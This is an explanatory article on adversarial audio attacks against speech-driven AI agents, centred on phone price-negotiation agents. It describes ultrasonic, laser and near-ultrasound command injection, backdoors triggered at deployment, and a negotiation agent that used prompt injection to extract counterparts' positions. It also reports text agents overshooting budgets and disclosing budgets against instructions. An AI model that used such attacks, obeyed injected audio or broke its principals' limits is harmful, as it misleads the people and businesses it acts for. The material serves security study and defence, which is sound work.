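# Adversarial Audio Attacks on AI Negotiation Agents and Other Speech-Driven Systems

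## How a speech-driven agent hears, and where an attacker can interfere

In an adversarial audio attack, the attacker adds sound to a recording, a phone line or a room to make a system mistakenly recognize words or instructions that a person listening to the same audio would not report. Researchers have studied such attacks on voice assistants and transcription software for about a decade. The targets now include speech-driven agents, which are AI systems that act on spoken input, for instance by booking an appointment, sending an email or making an offer for a load of freight.

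Bargaining by voice is a demanding case because a deal can depend on one number that somebody says once. No one appears to have published an attack on a voice agent during a price negotiation, so conclusions about negotiation have to be drawn from the large literature on attacks against speech models, some experiments with text-based bargaining agents, and accounts of phone agents that companies have deployed. Similarly, end-to-end studies of agents built on audio models are so few that *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a security survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), also draws on attacks against single components.

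### From a spoken price to an offer

Suppose a haulier phones a shipper's agent and asks for "eighteen to twenty-one hundred" dollars to move a load. That is his quoted range, the lowest and highest price he states. He doesn't disclose his reservation price, which is the worst price he will accept. Say it is $1,750, and the shipper has told its agent to pay no more than $2,000. Any price between those two figures suits both sides better than no deal, and negotiation theorists call this interval the zone of possible agreement. Here it is $250 wide, but if the shipper's limit were $1,700, there would be no zone. The agent starts with only its own limit, and its evidence about the haulier's limit arrives as sound.

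The speaker's words travel through the air as pressure waves, which add to the waves from other sounds around him. The microphone therefore receives one combined signal, with nothing to mark which part is speech. It converts that signal into a voltage, and it can also respond to sounds that people can't hear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, cite measurements in which small microphones responded between 0.5 and 20 Hz, below the range of hearing. Distortion in the microphone can also shift ultrasound down into the speech range.

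A converter then measures the voltage thousands of times a second. Samples can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, which limits what reaches the agent. OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers connect live audio to a model, accepts 24,000 samples a second, enough for frequencies up to 12,000 Hz. It also accepts G.711, the old telephone standard for coding audio, which uses 8,000 samples a second and so carries nothing above 4,000 Hz. An attack computed on a studio-quality file may therefore lose much of its signal on an ordinary phone line. However, Wang and colleagues list attacks that survive lossy audio codecs, which shrink a sound file by discarding detail, so compression is not a dependable defense.

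When audio arrives, the service may clean it and divide it into turns. OpenAI offers a noise filter that runs before the model and a voice-activity detector that detects when the caller has finished. The simpler version of the detector relies on volume and, by default, ends the turn after half a second of silence. If a haulier says "eighteen", stops to check something, and then continues with "to twenty-one hundred", the agent could already be responding to "eighteen".

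Next comes the conversion into acoustic features, the compact description on which a speech recogniser works. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, describe the classic version. Software slices the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then warps the frequency axis to the mel scale, which approximates the way people perceive pitch:

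m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), with f in hertz.

The step from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 521 mels and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138, so the features capture more detail at lower frequencies. Taking a logarithm approximates how people perceive loudness, and a final transform keeps the components that carry most of the information. A neural network assigns each frame a probability for every character, and a decoder searches for the most likely words, turning a raw string such as "ll-ok-kk" into "lock". Newer recognisers learn parts of this process that engineers once designed by hand, but they still map many different waveforms to the same text. That tolerance helps them cope with accents and poor phone connections, but attackers can also exploit it.

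The language model still has to interpret a word-perfect transcript. Taken literally, the haulier's phrase means 18 to 2,100, so the model has to supply the missing "hundred" and read the 18 as 1,800.

In the last step, the model acts on what it heard by filling in a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Here the call might record an offer and its amount. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. Before that point, the agent can drop a wrong guess about the number without consequence. Afterwards, an offer of $2,100 may be on its way to the haulier, and somebody has to retract it. Xu and colleagues also stress that executing a request is no evidence that the intended change took place, and that even seeing the change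 does not establish that the user got what he wanted. Similarly, a log entry reading "offer sent" is no evidence that the agent understood the quote.

### A transcript in the middle, or none

Engineers build the centre of this chain in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a text-only language model works from the transcript. In the other design, an audio-language model takes the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways these models take in sound. Some convert it into discrete tokens that sit alongside the text tokens, others project continuous acoustic features into the space where the model represents words, and a few combine both.

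In a cascade, the recogniser passes only text to the language model, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate have no influence on the reply, according to *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech models for live conversation. A negotiating agent could therefore miss a useful cue, since a haulier who drags out "twenty-one hundred" on a rising tone is perhaps inviting a lower bid. But the text can be checked before the agent responds, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests this design for anyone who wants to store the transcript and run policy checks at that point. A shipper could, for example, block any offer whose amount has no basis in the text of the call.

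An audio-language model may run without a transcript, and any transcript that does exist does not record what the model acted on. OpenAI leaves transcription off by default in Realtime sessions. If a developer turns it on, a separate recogniser processes the same audio, and OpenAI advises treating its output as guidance rather than "precisely what the model heard". Qwen Cloud, which serves the Qwen models, also specifies a second model for the transcript in its sample session. The recogniser and the speech model can disagree, as in a harmless example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), where the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident" but the speech model correctly understood an auto accident.

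The reverse case is more useful to an attacker. A perturbation that misled the audio-language model but not the recogniser would leave the right price in the log while the agent acted on the wrong one. OpenAI proposes asking the audio-language model itself for a transcript in a second request, which costs three to five times as much as ordinary transcription if the request covers only the latest turn. This should reduce mismatches, but the model processes the audio again under different instructions, so the transcript does not record how it interpreted the audio the first time.

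GPT-Live, another OpenAI product, uses a mixed arrangement. One model conducts the conversation and hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, while the developer's application controls permissions and business records. Developers can then put their checks at the handover.

How far the designs differ on the inside is an empirical question. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, frames it with a quantity called the acoustic surplus:

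ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Where the surplus is near zero, a cascade and an audio-language model built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Billa tested this by pairing Whisper, a widely used recogniser, with the language model inside each of three audio-language models, then comparing each cascade's answers with those of the matching audio-language model item by item. Ultravox came close to the prediction when sorting news stories into four topics. Its agreement with its cascade reached 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio departed from the prediction, with a kappa of 0.54 when judging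 whether a sentence was positive or negative.

A spoken price should have almost no acoustic surplus, because the words give the figure. Billa's result therefore suggests that some audio-language models will share a cascade's mistakes on prices and others will make their own, and a buyer cannot tell which from the product description. Cascades also lost less accuracy in background chatter. When the chatter was as loud as the speech, one Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that can be answered from the transcript alone, while the audio-language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. This is only weak evidence about which design better withstands a computed attack, because the tests used synthetic speech, models that are now old, and ordinary chatter.

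### Inaudible and imperceptible sound

Humans hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 Hz, but a model has no such limits of its own. Its input is a series of numbers, and any vibration that gets through the microphone, sampling and codec changes those numbers. The mel scale approximates how people perceive pitch, but nothing in the model discards sounds that a listener wouldn't notice.

People can miss a sound because it is inaudible or because it is imperceptible, and the two terms are easy to confuse. Inaudible sound lies outside the range of human hearing. Zhang and colleagues built a signal of this kind, with nearly all its energy below the audible band. Imperceptible sound lies within the range of hearing, but listeners do not notice it. Chen and colleagues, for example, shape their alterations to resemble the natural echo of a room. Even specialists use the terms loosely, and Zhang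 and colleagues apply both to their low-frequency signal.

A defender can filter out an inaudible signal because speech does not need those frequencies, but only if the microphone has not already converted the signal into the speech range. An imperceptible alteration occupies the same frequencies as the speech, so a filter that removed it would also damage the words. Some attacks do not need to be inaudible or imperceptible. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes plainly audible sounds that people take for noise but from which a recogniser extracts a command.

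### Who the attacker may be

In a price negotiation, the obvious attacker is the other party on the call. They control the audio they send, hear every reply, and can call again if an attempt fails. They usually have no access to the agent's internals, and they may not need crafted audio at all. In *Aegis* (2026), a series of security tests on voice agents, attacks on identity and data fell sharply when agents could only query a database instead of reading customer records directly. Misuse that depended on the model's compliance still succeeded at rates from 0.448 to 0.712.

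A bystander with a loudspeaker can add sound to a conversation but cannot change what the people in it say. In this over-the-air attack, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, so it has to survive echoes, distance and low-quality equipment. Attacks that insert audio directly into a digital file avoid these problems. On a phone call, the agent is software on a server with no microphone of its own, so the bystander would have to be near the human party. Smart speakers and meeting-room devices are more exposed because they have their own microphones.

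An attacker who supplies a recording, such as a voicemail with a quote in it or a meeting that the agent has to summarise, has time to prepare it. In the scenario of Chen and colleagues, the attacker alters only the audio and never learns what the user will ask the model to do with it, so a hidden instruction has to work whatever the request. Their scenario also covers people who join an online meeting and alter their own audio.

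Suppliers who train or adapt the model can interfere before it is deployed by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) classes backdoors as training-time attacks, separate from attacks on the signal. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that becomes active only when engineers convert the model to lower numerical precision for deployment, so inspecting the original model can miss it. A supplier can know the model completely without knowing anything about the haulier or his load. Wang and colleagues add that few researchers have tried backdoors on complete agents.

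Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to the waveform changes the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to probe the system from outside, exploit something that all recognisers share, or rely on transfer, where an attack computed on one model also works on another. The 2019 hidden-voice attack used no information about its targets. When played through a loudspeaker, it succeeded with all four phrases against the speech services of Google and Microsoft's Bing, and with three out of four against IBM's.

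The evidence on transfer has shifted. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that attacks computed by optimisation almost never transferred, even between two copies of one recogniser trained with the same data, settings and random starting values. Six years later Zhang and colleagues reported that a single waveform computed with one open model degraded five others, two of them closed commercial products. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, which only has to make the answer wrong, whereas a targeted attack has to force one chosen output. An untargeted attack on the haulier's quote might garble the figure, and a sensible agent would ask again. A targeted attack would change "twenty-one hundred" to "twenty-four hundred" without giving anyone a reason to ask. Keeping parameters secret also protects less than it seems, since Chen and colleagues point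 out that many providers publish their models or close relatives of them.

### Measures of attack and defence

Most of the published results come in one of five measures. The examples here are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken | "Eighty to twenty-one hundred" for "eighteen to twenty-one hundred": one word in four, or 25% |
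| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal | 30 of 40 altered recordings produce the chosen price: 75% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power), in decibels (dB) | Speech with 100 times the power of the noise: 20 dB; equal power: 0 dB |
| True positive rate | Share of attacked inputs that a detector flags | 90 of 100 attacked calls: 90% |
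| False positive rate | Share of clean inputs that a detector flags by mistake | 50 of 1,000 clean calls: 5% |

Word error rate counts all word errors equally. If the only mistake in a 500-word call is "eighty" for "eighteen", the rate is a low 0.2%, but that mistake could wreck the negotiation. Attack success rates can be compared only between attacks with similar goals, because making a model refuse a request is a different task from making it state a particular number. In attack papers, the "noise" in the signal-to-noise ratio is often the perturbation itself, in which case a higher ratio means a quieter attack.

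The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 calls are under attack, the detector in the table catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 clean calls, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

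## AI agents that negotiate prices by phone

Freight brokerage is the best-documented business in which AI agents bargain over the phone. A freight broker takes a load from a shipper and finds a trucking company, called a carrier, to move it. The broker keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges, so it gains every dollar it negotiates off the carrier's rate. Much of the work is short, similar calls that each settle a single price, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation.

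### What the companies claim

HappyRobot, a San Francisco company, sells voice agents for these calls. In *Circle Logistics x HappyRobot*, a case study on HappyRobot's website, Becker describes how Circle Logistics, a freight broker, uses them. The agent tells the carrier about the load, negotiates the rate, confirms the booking, runs fraud checks, and enters the details into the broker's systems during the call. Becker claims that the broker now books 18% of its freight with "zero human touch" and that its margins are 10% higher because the agents negotiate consistently. He gives no baseline for the margins and doesn't say how often the agents record a wrong rate. If no human touches those bookings, presumably no employee compares the recorded rate with what the carrier said.

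Other accounts of HappyRobot are hardly more independent. Microsoft, which supports the company through its start-up programme, claims in a promotional profile that the agents get better rates by analysing live offers and market data. Ellison (2026), in *HappyRobot Wants $1.2 Billion to Run Your Freight by Voice*, reports that eight of the ten largest US freight brokers run the agents in production. The article cites no source for this count and is credited to a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote it. No one appears to have checked any of these figures independently.

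A second company, Freight Technologies, has published more about how its system works. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the company, describes SPOTS, which bargains with carriers over WhatsApp. It starts each negotiation with a target price and a maximum price. If the two sides have not agreed after 30 minutes, a voice agent phones the carrier on the shipper's behalf and continues in Spanish with the same two prices.

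### How well phone agents hear amounts

Popoca Moran and colleagues also measured how well such agents recognise spoken prices. One of the researchers recorded 47 lines as a Mexican carrier might say them, and the team converted the recordings to the telephone format of 8,000 samples per second. A program then played the carrier's part in 77 calls to each of three agents. The calls covered five scenarios, including a cooperative carrier, a haggler and one who opened far above the shipper's maximum. Two of the agents were cascades that used the same speech recogniser and language model but different open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was OpenAI's GPT-Live.

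The researchers calculated the word error rate and a separate error rate for sums of money. The second is the number of wrong, missing and extra amounts divided by the number of amounts spoken, with "eighteen thousand" and "18,000" counted as the same.

| Agent | Word error rate | Error on amounts | Calls in which an "ok" led to a recorded agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat cascade | 6.03% | 13.01% | 3 of 15 |
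| LiveKit cascade | 4.93% | 12.61% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% | 0 of 15 |

The cascades made roughly one error for every eight amounts, although their transcripts were about 95% accurate overall. These errors occurred without any attack, and the only added noise was a faint hiss like that of a phone line. An attacker who wants a negotiating agent to mishear a price may therefore be targeting a system that already does so fairly often. The same weakness would affect a consumer service that phones shops and reports their prices, and the user would have no reason to doubt a wrong figure.

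However, these rates come from one speaker's audio, which never passed through a real telephone network. Both cascades used the same recogniser, Deepgram's nova-3, so the high error on amounts may be a weakness of that product in Spanish. The GPT-Live figure does not measure how often the agent misunderstood prices, because its transcript does not record how the model interpreted the audio. The scenario descriptions mention single amounts and corrections such as "seventeen no, eighteen", but no price ranges.

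The last column of the table comes from a separate set of calls in which the program sometimes talked over the agent. Some of these interruptions were backchannels, the short sounds such as "uh-huh" or "ok" that listeners make to show they are paying attention. With default settings, the cascades stopped speaking at almost every backchannel and often took it as the carrier's answer. The counts are small, and the researchers did not test them statistically. But an agent did cross the commitment boundary on a single word, and an attacker should find it easier to make an agent hear a false "ok" than a false price.

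All three agents had one safeguard against their own mistakes. Before an agent could say a price, it had to submit the amount to a software tool, which returned only "accepted" or "rejected". Only the tool had access to the maximum of 21,000 pesos, so the language model could not exceed it through this route or reveal it to a persistent carrier. A misheard price could still lead the agent to offer any amount the tool allowed below that maximum. Tool calls of all kinds added about a second to the carrier's wait.

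### Letting a formula set the price

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, take pricing away from the language model altogether. Two of the three work for a freight brokerage business. In their design a formula computes every offer, and the model only translates between numbers and ordinary language:

offer(t) = r_min + t^(1/β) · (r_target − r_min).

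Here t runs from 0 to 1 over the negotiation, r_min is the lowest rate in the broker's price band, and r_target is the rate that the broker's pricing software currently recommends. The exponent depends on β, which controls how quickly the broker concedes. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the spread, which is the gap between r_min and r_target as a percentage of r_min.

Suppose r_min is $1,800. If the target is $1,827, the spread is 1.5% and β is 2, so the broker has conceded 71% of the gap halfway through the negotiation. If the target is $1,908, the spread is 6% and β is 0.5, so the broker has conceded only 25% at the same point. This is meant to secure a truck quickly when haggling would save little money, and to hold out when it would save more. If the pricing software changes the target during a negotiation, a second rule restarts the curve from the broker's last offer, so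 the broker never lowers its offer.

In 115,125 simulated negotiations over invented loads, the method never lowered an earlier offer. Its agreement rates and savings were similar to those of a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices.

The formula doesn't include the carrier's price, which matters only when the broker decides whether to accept. The broker accepts if the carrier's rate is no higher than the broker's next offer. Suppose the carrier says $2,100. If the language model mistakenly passes on $2,800, the broker's next offer stays the same. If it passes on $1,200, the broker accepts a price the carrier never named. An agent that adjusts its offers to the other side's price would be vulnerable to errors in both directions. These conclusions are inferred from the formula rather than from any test with speech.

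### How text-based agents handle their limits

Most research on language models that set their own prices has been done in text. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the retail prices of 100 real products in electronics, vehicles and real estate, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. They then ran negotiations over 50 of these products. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its user's budget, and the seller also knew the wholesale cost. The buyer sent the first message, and negotiations could last up to 30 rounds. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller, against the other models and against itself.

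The budget varied from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest level no acceptable deal existed, so buyer agents should have walked away, but some did not. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an overall out-of-budget rate of 11.76%, compared with 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a short summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a buyer with a $500 budget whose agent paid $900 for a $1,000 iPhone.

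Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its offers on that number. Buyers with large budgets also tended to settle early, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

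Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of having the weaker agent by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing in this part of the study completed. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. Stanford HAI describes the seller's loss as lost profit, but the figures are average sale prices. Profit would fall more steeply because the seller's costs stay the same. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so these percentages must mostly reflect the houses in the sample. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

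Newer models are much better at staying within a budget, though not all of them are. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested buyers on 128 products, four times each, and recorded how often they proposed more than their budget. GPT-5.4 never did so with high reasoning effort and did so in 0.78% of cases without reasoning. One version of Qwen3-30B exceeded its budget in 25.39% of cases without reasoning and 6.25% with it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B still exceeded its budget in 15.62% of cases.

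Liu and colleagues also trained a model to bargain, using a reward for each completed deal:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the final price. Buying at the seller's cost earns 1, while paying the whole budget or leaving without a deal earns 0. If the buyer ever proposed more than its budget, the negotiation ended with a score of −1. Training cut the overshoot rate from 10.35% to 0.10%, and on completed deals the buyer's share of the available savings rose from 24% to 84%. In one example, the buyer had $56 for a $70 beauty product. The untrained model opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller resisted, whereas the trained one opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

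Closing deals within the limit does not show that an agent bargains well. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which each of 13 models bargains 1,800 times with a counterpart whose behaviour the researchers fully control. Twelve models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the available surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. All 13 did worse on average when the counterpart's wording revealed its attitude than when the wording was neutral. The researchers attribute this to friendly messages that drew out concessions and pressuring ones that led to brittle behaviour. An audio-language model could also react to tone of voice.

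### Strange arguments and direct questions

An agent can know the exact price and still accept a bad one. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, describes how Microsoft researchers tested this in a simple market for coffee beans. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4, while the buyer had $30 and valued each at $8, so any price in between would benefit both. When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without special instructions, every result left both better off.

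The researchers then generated about 30,000 odd bargaining strategies by giving a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles as inspiration. An article on the mathematics of neural networks led to a buyer who claimed that his wallet's algorithm could not pay more than $3 a bean. In another strategy, the buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2. Against buyers with these strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 17.1%. Familiar pressure tactics had much less effect. Huang and colleagues suspect that models learn to resist common tricks but not claims that a human seller would dismiss.

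The rates from these experiments measure different failures, so the table compares the models within each row only.

| Experiment | Failure counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyer accepts a price above its budget | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Seller accepts a price below wholesale cost | 0.31% (o4-mini) | 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
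| Liu and colleagues | Buyer proposes a price above its budget | 0.00% (GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning) | 25.39% (Qwen3-30B, without reasoning) |
| TERMS-Bench | Agent breaks a price limit or makes an invalid move | 0.00% (seven models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Huang and colleagues | Seller takes a loss against a buyer with an odd strategy | 0.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 17.1% (Qwen3-4B) |

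The largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), looked at which bargaining styles work. It was a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another 180,098 times over the price of furniture, a rental contract and a job contract. Friendly agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Assertive agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations failed.

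In the competition between AI agents studied by Vaccaro and colleagues, one of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, the placing of instructions in a message so that the model reading it follows them. This agent got its counterparts to reveal their positions, then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they proposed something worse than they had already disclosed. It finished in the bottom 12% on its counterparts' ratings of the experience. A carrier could try the same approach on the phone, but the competition covered only single encounters between AI agents, so its results don't include a success rate against an agent that talks to people.

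### What clean text can show about a misheard price

In all of these experiments, the agent received the other side's price exactly as stated. Liu and colleagues put it in a labelled field, separate from the conversation. The results can therefore help explain only what happens after a wrong number has entered the negotiation.

The numbers seem to matter more than the words around them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, tested agents that exchanged only offers and decisions, with no conversation. The agreement rate fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average negotiation lengthened from 2.98 to 3.15 rounds. If agents can bargain almost as well with prices alone, a false price should do more damage than a few garbled words elsewhere in the call. The agent would probably treat the false price as evidence of what the other side will accept, like the sellers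 who based their offers on a disclosed budget.

The experiments also show why a spending limit gives only partial protection. In the example of the haulier who would accept $1,750 and the shipper's agent with a limit of $2,000, the agent could mishear "eighteen hundred" and pay $1,900 without exceeding its budget. The overshoot rate would not count this error, but the agent's score on the reward that Liu and colleagues used would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The trained model almost always stays within budget, but that would not help here, because it compares the limit with the number it received.

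Experiments with clean text cannot show how often an agent would notice that a price sounded wrong and ask the caller to repeat it. The counterpart with "noisy" prices in TERMS-Bench, which the models handled reasonably well, does not test this either, because the noise changes the offer the counterpart actually makes and the agent still reads that offer correctly. Text experiments between two AI agents also cannot show whether a human caller would correct a mistake. A haulier would probably object to an offer below the price he had just named, but he has little reason to object to a higher one.

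It also would not make sense to estimate how often phone agents lose money by multiplying the 13% error on amounts by one of the failure rates in the table, because those failures came from agents that knew the true price. Popoca Moran and colleagues did use speech, but they say they did not measure whether their agents negotiated well.

No published study appears to have tested an audio attack on an AI agent negotiating a price. Popoca Moran and colleagues had agents negotiate by voice, but without an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues and the Microsoft team included manipulative opponents in their experiments, but the opponents communicated in text. Chen and colleagues attacked commercial voice agents with crafted audio, but in tasks other than negotiation.

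Researchers could fill part of this gap without crafting any audio by taking an existing text benchmark and replacing one of the counterpart's prices with a number that recognisers often confuse with it, without telling the counterpart. The difference in the final price and the share of agents that asked for confirmation would show how much a successful attack on a spoken price could cost.

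## Ultrasonic commands to voice assistants

An attacker who wants an agent to mishear a price can avoid alerting people nearby by sending speech as ultrasound, which is too high for them to hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used ultrasound to make voice assistants place calls, open a website and switch phones to airplane mode. Assistants at the time, such as Siri and Alexa, matched short commands to a fixed set of actions and did not negotiate. But the attack exploits the microphone and its circuits, so it could also work against a newer speech-driven agent on the same kind of device.

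### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A phone's low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of hearing, and the converter behind it typically takes 44,100 samples a second, too few to represent anything much above 22,000 Hz. Ultrasonic commands get past both because the microphone and amplifier change the signal first. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound pressure, but real microphones and amplifiers add a small component proportional to the square of the pressure, a flaw called non-linearity.

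The attacker takes an ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength in step with a voice signal m(t). If s is the sound at the microphone, and a and b are constants that depend on the hardware, then:

output = a·s + b·s², with s = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

s² = ½ · (1 + m(t))² · (1 + cos(4πft))

output after the filter = b/2 + b·m(t) + (b/2)·m(t)²

The second line follows from the identity cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x). The filter removes a·s and the part of s² around twice the tone's frequency, because both are ultrasonic. It leaves a constant, which makes no sound, and the spoken command b·m(t), which is now at ordinary speech frequencies. The last term is distortion, which is m(t)/2 times as large as the command, or a fifth as large when m(t) is 0.4.

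The recovered command's strength is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's pressure, which also limits the attack's range. When the distance from a loudspeaker doubles in open air, sound pressure roughly halves, so the recovered command falls to about a quarter of its former strength, while an ordinary voice falls only to about half. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech.

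### The first tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, in a laboratory about as noisy as an office. They ran separate tests for waking an assistant with a phrase such as "Hey Siri" and for giving a command to an assistant that was already awake. A command counted as a success only if the assistant recognized every word correctly. The table gives the greatest distances at which the attack worked on some of the devices.

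| Device | Assistant | Command understood | Assistant woken |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Built-in system | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
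| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

The hardware made a large difference. The range for commands to Siri was 175 cm on the iPhone 4s but only 4 cm on the iPhone 6s. Even two iPhone SEs with the same specifications differed, at 30 and 21 cm. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by another team, reported longer ranges the same year, with 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

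Longer commands failed more often in noise. With street noise playing, an Apple Watch responded to "Hey Siri" 90% of the time but to "Turn on airplane mode" only 30%. Zhang and colleagues also note that a telephone number is harder to convey than a question about the weather, because the assistant needs every digit but can answer the question if it recognises only the word "weather". A price is more like the telephone number, because an attacker who wants the agent to record $1,900 gains little if it recognises only "hundred".

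### Through tables, windows and ordinary loudspeakers

DolphinAttack needed special equipment close to the target, with nothing in between. Later attacks removed these restrictions one at a time, but none removed them all.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, fixed a small transmitter to the underside of a table and sent the ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through metal, glass and fibreboard, but not through a plastic table. It reached 30 feet (about 9 metres) along an aluminium strip, the longest the researchers could buy, but only about half a metre on fibreboard. Objects on the table made little difference.

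The attack failed on two phones, the Huawei Mate 9 and the Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both of which have curved backs. To find out why it failed, Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and on a Xiaomi phone that had been vulnerable. The attack still worked only on the Xiaomi phone, so they concluded that the Samsung's body had probably dampened the vibrations.

The attack was also interactive. A first command turned the phone's volume down, and a microphone hidden under the table picked up replies too quiet for the owner to notice. In demonstrations, the attacker got the phone to read out a passcode from a text message and held a conversation with the owner's friend in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. This is closer to negotiation than a single command is, because the attacker can respond to what the other side says.

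Nearby conversation interfered when the attacker dictated a text message. If people talked very loudly while the attacker was reactivating the assistant, the phone missed the entire message half the time. At more moderate volumes, the phone almost always added some of their words to the end of the message. With fixed commands, Google Assistant ignored the extra speech. A negotiating agent also has to accept open-ended speech, so an injected price could end up in the same transcript as the real speaker's words.

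*Light Commands* (2020) describes an attack that uses a laser instead of sound. The attacker varies the laser's brightness in step with a voice signal and points it at the microphone, which responds to the light as if it were sound. The researchers injected commands into devices that used Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, from more than 100 metres away and through clear glass windows. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so the attack can't reach a phone in a pocket. Defences that detect ultrasound would not help, because the attack doesn't produce any.

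*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) presents an attack that uses ordinary loudspeakers instead of special transmitters. These loudspeakers can play frequencies up to about 22,000 Hz, and most adults hear little above 16,000 Hz, so the attack must fit in the narrow band between the two. DolphinAttack's signal is too wide for this band because it contains two mirror-image copies of the speech, one on each side of the tone. NUIT transmits only one copy. An attacker can hide the signal in an app, a website or a video, and the victim's own loudspeaker then plays it to a microphone on the same device or on another one up to 4.6 metres away.

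Strictly speaking, part of this signal is imperceptible rather than inaudible. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the band from 18,000 to 20,000 Hz because children can hear it.

### Tests on newer phones and audio-language models

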